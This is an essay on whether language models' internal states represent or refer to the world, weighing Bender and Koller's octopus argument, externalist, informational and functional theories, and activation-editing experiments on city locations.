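Success in an unfamiliar environment is better evidence of a world model than success in a familiar one, because it can't come from memorised answers. Suppose a prompt describes an invented building, and a model can reach any room on request, find another way when a door is locked, and give the same directions from a given position whichever route it took there. The model must be using information about the layout, not just a rule learned for one route. If it succeeds at enough goals that take many steps, the theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that we could recover a good approximation of how the building works from its choices.

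A model giving directions through a building described in its prompt can consult the description before every move. It might search the text for the right sentence each time, write itself a floor plan, or form a map in its activations. All three methods would produce the same directions, but they would probably fail in different ways, for example if the description were very long or the model had to answer without writing anything. Varying these conditions can therefore narrow down which method the model is using.

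Failure is no easier to interpret. A network with an accurate record of a chessboard can still produce an illegal move. In the taxi networks, a poor compression score might mean that there is no usable map, or that there is one but patterns learned from the training routes also affect each turn. To help decide between these, a researcher could change the location encoded in the activations to another intersection, much as others edited the encoded discs in Othello-GPT. If the network then produced turns that were legal at the new intersection but not at the old one, it would be using its record of the location, even if inconsistently.

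## Whether the representations are about the world or about text

Editing the location encoded in the taxi network's activations could show that the network uses this encoding. But the network has only received lists of directions, so a sceptic could describe the encoding as a summary of which directions can come next, without mentioning Manhattan. A language model that encodes the latitude of Paris raises the same question of whether the encoding is about the world or about text.

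### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that training on text can't connect a model with the world. They define "form" as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and "meaning" as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent that a speaker uses it to convey. They define understanding e as recovering i. A second relation pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. Training text supplies expressions but neither intents nor conventional meanings, so they conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn either relation.

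In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which has followed similar messages before. Then a bear attacks the speaker, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

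The bear example is now a poor prediction of how language models behave. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day chatbots answer such questions easily, partly because their training text contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever mention. But the conclusion about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. Bender and Koller would say that the islander supplies the meaning of even a helpful reply, as she did with the reply about the catapult.

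Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether the internal states of a "text-bound" model, one whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text, can represent the world. The activations of such a model may mirror similarities between colours, but so does the way people use colour words. The model may work well because its activations match the statistics of the words, in which case the match with the colours is only a side effect. The same doubt applies to activations that resemble a map, since word co-occurrence alone is enough to produce a rough map.

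### Names with a history

One answer to the octopus argument is that training text is more than form, because people wrote it about particular things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though what he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. His sentence is about Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing about anyone.

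Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam argued for it by imagining a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have had the same beliefs about "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms by relying on experts who can tell them apart.

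According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a model's word "Paris" can refer to the city only if the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to the city. The model doesn't need experience of Paris. They think chatbots look more like members of such a community than ants whose tracks happen to spell words, since chatbots use words in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have proved that chatbots are members.

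*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Saul Kripke's theory, which Mandelkern and Linzen use, also requires an intention. Someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey the replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention because it makes the model reproduce patterns in how people use words. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, since people can pass on a name by repeating it mechanically. Neither reply easily covers new names, such as one a model gives to part of a picture it has drawn with typed characters, because a new name has no earlier use to inherit.

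A history of use also explains very little about the model. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that a badly trained model might learn only that capital letters often follow full stops. That model would still have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) finds that inherited histories do not fully describe a model's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim to the words a model produces, so they could be right about "Paris" even if nothing in the model's activations represented the city.

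### Information and error

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply a similar idea directly to activations. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely when there is smoke. Cats cause people to write about cats, the writing shapes a model during training, and the model then produces characteristic activations when a text mentions cats. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why such a long causal chain should stop the activations from carrying information about cats. A sign can also carry information about something that didn't cause it. A fall in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the reading carries information about the storm.

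Williams is doubtful, because people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a good objection to treating the word as a signal of the writer's surroundings, but it matters less for stable facts such as the latitude of Paris, which people who write about it mostly get right wherever they are.

It is harder to explain how such a state could be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state usually caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore requires that a representation can be wrong, in addition to the conditions of information and use. *Representation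 in large language models* (2025) drops this requirement, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves.

Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher checks whether a probe reads "plural" from the activations, changes the activations to encode "singular", and sees whether the model now writes the correct verb. Similarly, if a model said that Paris was south of Lyon, a probe might find that its encoded latitude for Paris was too low, and raising that value might correct the answer. That would be good evidence that a wrong internal value caused the mistake. But the value would disagree with both the city's location and what nearly everyone writes about it, so the test wouldn't show which of the two it was supposed to match. Millière and Buckner say that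 deciding this requires a theory of what the internal state is for.

### Correspondence is cheap

Søgaard looks for part of the answer in structural correspondence, in which relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among things in the world, even though the numbers for "dog" needn't resemble a dog. He argues that models must have learned more than how words relate to one another, because researchers can match words across languages without a dictionary, by comparing the words' arrangements, and can also match words with images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because French and English speakers talk about much the same things in much the same combinations. Søgaard claims only that it supports "weak" reference, which connects words with some representation of the world, such as a set of images.

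In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to relying on structure alone, which he directed at Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Paris, Lyon and Marseille lie in that order from north to south. We can pair a spoon, a shoe and a cloud with the three cities. We can then define a relation R that holds between two of these objects exactly when the first one's city is north of the second one's. R mirrors "is north of" perfectly, and the same method works with any three activation patterns. If any relation is allowed, a correspondence shows only that there are enough objects to pair with the cities.

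Søgaard replies that researchers use a fixed measure of similarity between lists of activations, one the model's own computations depend on, rather than inventing the relation afterwards. This rules out the spoon and the shoe, but a probe brings back some of the freedom to choose a relation that fits. If ten cities were placed at random, the chance that a given direction in the activations would put them in the right order from north to south would be 1 in 10!, or 1 in 3,628,800. But a layer with 4,096 activations has so many directions that one of them will almost certainly put ten cities in any order a researcher likes. The match is therefore informative only if it also holds for cities that weren't used to choose the direction. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did work on new places, so chance doesn't explain their results, though word statistics still might.

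### What a correspondence has to do

Williams concludes that a structure represents something only if the system exploits the correspondence between the two. His main example is the rat, whose brain contains place cells. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. According to several theories of navigation, the brain uses these connections to plan a short route before the rat moves. If so, the rat reaches its goal because the connections between cells match the connections between places.

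Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later computations respond to the relation in question. Neurons differ slightly in colour, for example, and someone could find a pattern in those colours that matched the layout of a town. The pattern wouldn't represent the town, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. In a language model, the computation has to respond to the relation that does the mirroring, such as the distance or direction between two states. Showing that a change to an activation changes the output isn't enough. Williams thinks the vector that turns countries into capitals may be an example, although adding it had no effect in 37% of the cases tested.

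The second condition, success relevance, is that the system does better at its task because the two structures match. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might even respond to the distances between its own states. But the match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies, so it fails this condition.

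To apply this condition, we have to know what a language model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first and most go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". If its task is to name the capital, it has failed, because success depends on matching the facts about Poland. But if its task is to produce the most likely next word, it has succeeded, because its answer matches what most people still write about Poland.

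Williams suggests settling this by looking at how the behaviour arose, an approach he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A frog snaps at small dark moving things. Frogs kept this habit because many of those things were flies, so the frog's task is to catch flies, and it fails if it swallows a pellet. For a language model, the corresponding history is its training.

### Likely text and good answers

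Next-token prediction rewards the model for predicting a writer's mistakes. In training on human feedback, people compare answers and choose the ones they find more helpful or honest, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model is adjusted to score well with that network. A false answer such as "Warsaw" can then lower the model's score because it is false, even where next-token prediction would have rewarded it.

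Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière base their theory of reference on this difference in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). As Millière and Buckner explain it, training text causally connects a model to the world, but predicting text does not by itself give the model's states the function of representing the world. Human feedback can give them that function by retaining states that help produce factually accurate answers. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière accept that the states of some models can also acquire this function in limited domains without human feedback.

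Even without feedback, a model might represent the world in order to predict text. Williams suggests that a model could imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the real capitals and then introducing mistakes. The state that helps it predict the text would then be about the world.

Human feedback also depends on the world only indirectly, through raters' beliefs. In Williams's example, raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw" too, so their feedback is only as accurate about Poland as their beliefs are. This isn't necessarily a decisive objection, since teachers pass on their mistakes to children as well, and raters can look things up. But it means that human feedback differs from next-token prediction only in degree, because people's beliefs about Poland also shape what they write.

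Søgaard has a different objection to Mollo and Millière's theory. Suppose a model already answers so well that training on feedback leaves every parameter unchanged. The copies from before and after this training are identical, yet on the theory only the later one would refer to Paris. He finds this absurd, especially once people share both copies online. A defender could reply that feedback can give a state a function by keeping it as it is, much as natural selection preserves a useful trait. Søgaard's own view also makes it harder for him to object, because he holds that internal structure and outside history both help to fix reference. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, identical speakers already refer to different things. His objection is stronger against the idea that one copy refers to Paris while the other refers to nothing.

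### Separating the facts from the statistics

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on how its activations correspond to the world or to word statistics. Sydney probably appears with Australia in text more often than Canberra does, and Lagos with Nigeria more often than Abuja does. A researcher could therefore adjust a layer's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment helps more. An adjustment helps a model trained only to predict text if it makes the actual next words more probable, and helps a model trained on feedback if it makes the answers more accurate.

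The closest experiment to this so far is one from 2023 by Chen and colleagues, which Williams discusses. They moved the encoded positions of cities towards or away from their true coordinates in two small models, then asked which country each city was in. Moving the positions away made the answers much less accurate, while moving them closer made the answers only slightly more accurate. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text, and they didn't try adjusting the positions towards word statistics instead.

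Even Williams's full experiment would rule out only simple statistics. Sydney may be the city people mention most often with Australia, but after "The capital of Australia is" they nearly always write "Canberra". A record of which city people call the capital would therefore match the real capitals almost perfectly. It would differ from them only where most people are wrong, as in the Kraków example, and it is hard to see where a model trained only on text could learn the truth in such cases.

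A language model could learn a fact from indirect evidence even when most of its training text gets that fact wrong. To test this, researchers could write training texts about an invented country in which nearly everyone names one city as the capital, while scattered reports of where parliament meets and where ambassadors live point to another. A model might continue "The capital is" with the first city but use an internal record of the second to predict where the next minister will resign. It would then be keeping the state of the country separate from what people say about it. Because the country is invented, this would demonstrate an ability rather than a representation of a real place, but a model with this ability could also correct for mistakes in what people write about a real country such as Poland.

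### A model of appropriate text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, draws on the philosophy of scientific models to argue that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, because the map represents Lisbon whatever its user does with it. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which its makers define when they select training texts and reward certain answers. On this view, if a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", its output stands for the English word, not a kind of astronomical object. Ruyant treats a conversation with a chatbot as a fiction in which the model helps the user imagine how a suitable conversation would go.

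Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that language models represent the world directly. Many tokens are fragments that stand for nothing, such as "und", "es" and "ired" in "undesired". The models learn from texts, not from measurements of the world. Their makers call them models of language. The point about tokens is weak, since "Paris" refers to a city even though the letter P refers to nothing. The name isn't strong evidence either. If practice can establish what a model represents, as Ruyant allows, then people who routinely consult chatbots about cities may be changing the norm for what language models represent.

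His conclusion also concerns the whole model, so the model's internal states could still be about the world. Similarly, a ghostwriter whose job is to produce text that sounds like a client can still keep notes about real events.

### Images, tools and tested answers

The octopus argument applies only to systems trained on form alone, and the leading models of 2026 also process images. Bender and Koller say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from several objects. A model trained on captioned photographs can pick out pictures of the Eiffel Tower. Goldstein and Levinstein add that such models use the same basic design as text-only ones, so the design itself doesn't prevent a connection with the world.

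If representation is based on function, whether a model's states represent the world depends on whether training selected them for that purpose. Millière and Buckner conclude that neither images nor a body are necessary or sufficient for representing the world. A network trained only to predict likely captions for images still has a version of the problem that text-only models have, because a wrong caption that most people would write counts as a success.

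Tools can bring in facts that the training text lacked. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model that could search the Polish government's website could answer "Kraków" that day. But searching after training doesn't change what training selected for. Changing that requires rewards that depend on results. If developers reward a model only when its letter reaches the Polish parliament, sending the letter to Warsaw after the move fails, whatever people write or believe. Williams gives the example of a robot that uses a language model to fetch a sponge and wipe up a spilled drink, where success depends on the sponge itself. He regards a program that acts in a web browser as an intermediate case.

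In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on huge amounts of code without ever receiving an example of what a program does. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Developers now also train models by running the code the models write and rewarding them when it passes tests. This training depends on what the programs do, so the argument's main premise no longer holds for code. The model may still not have learned everything Bender and Koller mean by meaning, since tests cover only some inputs and a pass or fail gives little information about the rest.

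Rewards for correct answers are more mixed, because a computer can check a proof step by step but usually checks an answer about geography against one that somebody wrote down. If the answer key still wrongly lists "Warsaw", training rewards that answer. Neither kind of reward gives a model's state for Paris a function unless training tests something about Paris.

It is also hard to show that a reward is the reason a state exists. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training kept it for that reason. They tested both an agent that acts on commands in a simulated grid and a set of pretrained word vectors. In each case they found evidence that the mechanism contributes to present performance, but could not certify why training had kept it. The same problem arises with chatbots. A model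 probably learns Paris's location from text, long before it receives any feedback. To find out whether feedback affected that state, someone would have to compare versions trained with and without accurate feedback.

### Paris and the Emerald City

L. Frank Baum put the Emerald City at the centre of the land of Oz. Suppose a model encodes the Emerald City's position relative to the countries around it and Paris's position relative to other French cities, and uses both to answer questions about directions. The theories differ on what these representations are about.

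| What determines reference or representation | Paris | The Emerald City |
|---|---|---|
| History of the name | The word refers to the city if the model belongs to the community of speakers | The name goes back to Baum's book and not to a city |
| Information | The state carries information about the city, by way of texts | The state carries information about what Baum and later writers wrote |
| Exploited correspondence | The state represents French geography if the match with France explains the model's success | The state can only match the layout that the books describe |
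| Function given by feedback | The state represents the city if training kept it because it made answers about Paris accurate | Accurate answers are those that agree with the books |
| Norms of use | The model represents appropriate text about Paris | The model represents appropriate text about the Emerald City |

The fictional city is hardest to explain on the informational account. The model's state for Paris carries information about the city, the people who described it and the texts they wrote, while its state for the Emerald City carries information only about the people and the texts. If the Emerald City state is about texts, we need a reason why the Paris state isn't about texts too. Function can provide one, because answers about Paris should be checked against the city and answers about the Emerald City against the book.

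Ruyant's view avoids the problem by treating both cities alike, but the difference between correcting an answer against a city and correcting it against a book must then come entirely from the users.

A model might use the same mechanism to represent Paris and the Emerald City. This wouldn't count against it, because a person may read a map of Oz in the same way as a map of France. A more useful test is whether the model also encodes that the Emerald City is fictional, and uses this information. If it does, and researchers changed only that part of the activations, the model should start to treat the Emerald City as somewhere a person could fly to and a surveyor could measure. If the model only stopped writing the word "fictional", the distinction would be much shallower. Either result would show something about how the model organises what it has read, but not whether its state for Paris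 refers to the actual city, because the model could have learned the distinction between real and fictional places from text too.

### What measurements can settle

Several of these disagreements can be tested experimentally. Researchers can test whether a model's computations respond to the relations between its states for cities, whether its answers improve more when those states match the map or when they match word statistics, whether training on feedback changes them, and whether the model can recover a fact that most of its training text gets wrong. Williams and Søgaard both think structure matters, and they differ mainly over how much of this evidence already exists. Søgaard thinks studies have shown that models perform better when their structure matches the world more closely, while Williams thinks nobody has yet separated the effect of matching the world from the effect of matching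 word statistics.

Other disagreements would remain even if we knew every parameter of the model and every step of its training. We could still ask whether two identical copies with different histories can differ in what they represent, or whether a name needs an intention behind it. These questions concern what we should mean by "refer" and "represent". Quigley and Maynard have researchers declare a standard before testing, so that the verdict applies only relative to that standard. Two researchers can then agree that a state for Paris meets one standard and fails another, but they can't use the measurements to decide which standard to adopt. A more accurate latitude for Paris won't satisfy Bender and Koller if they require a link to communicative intent.
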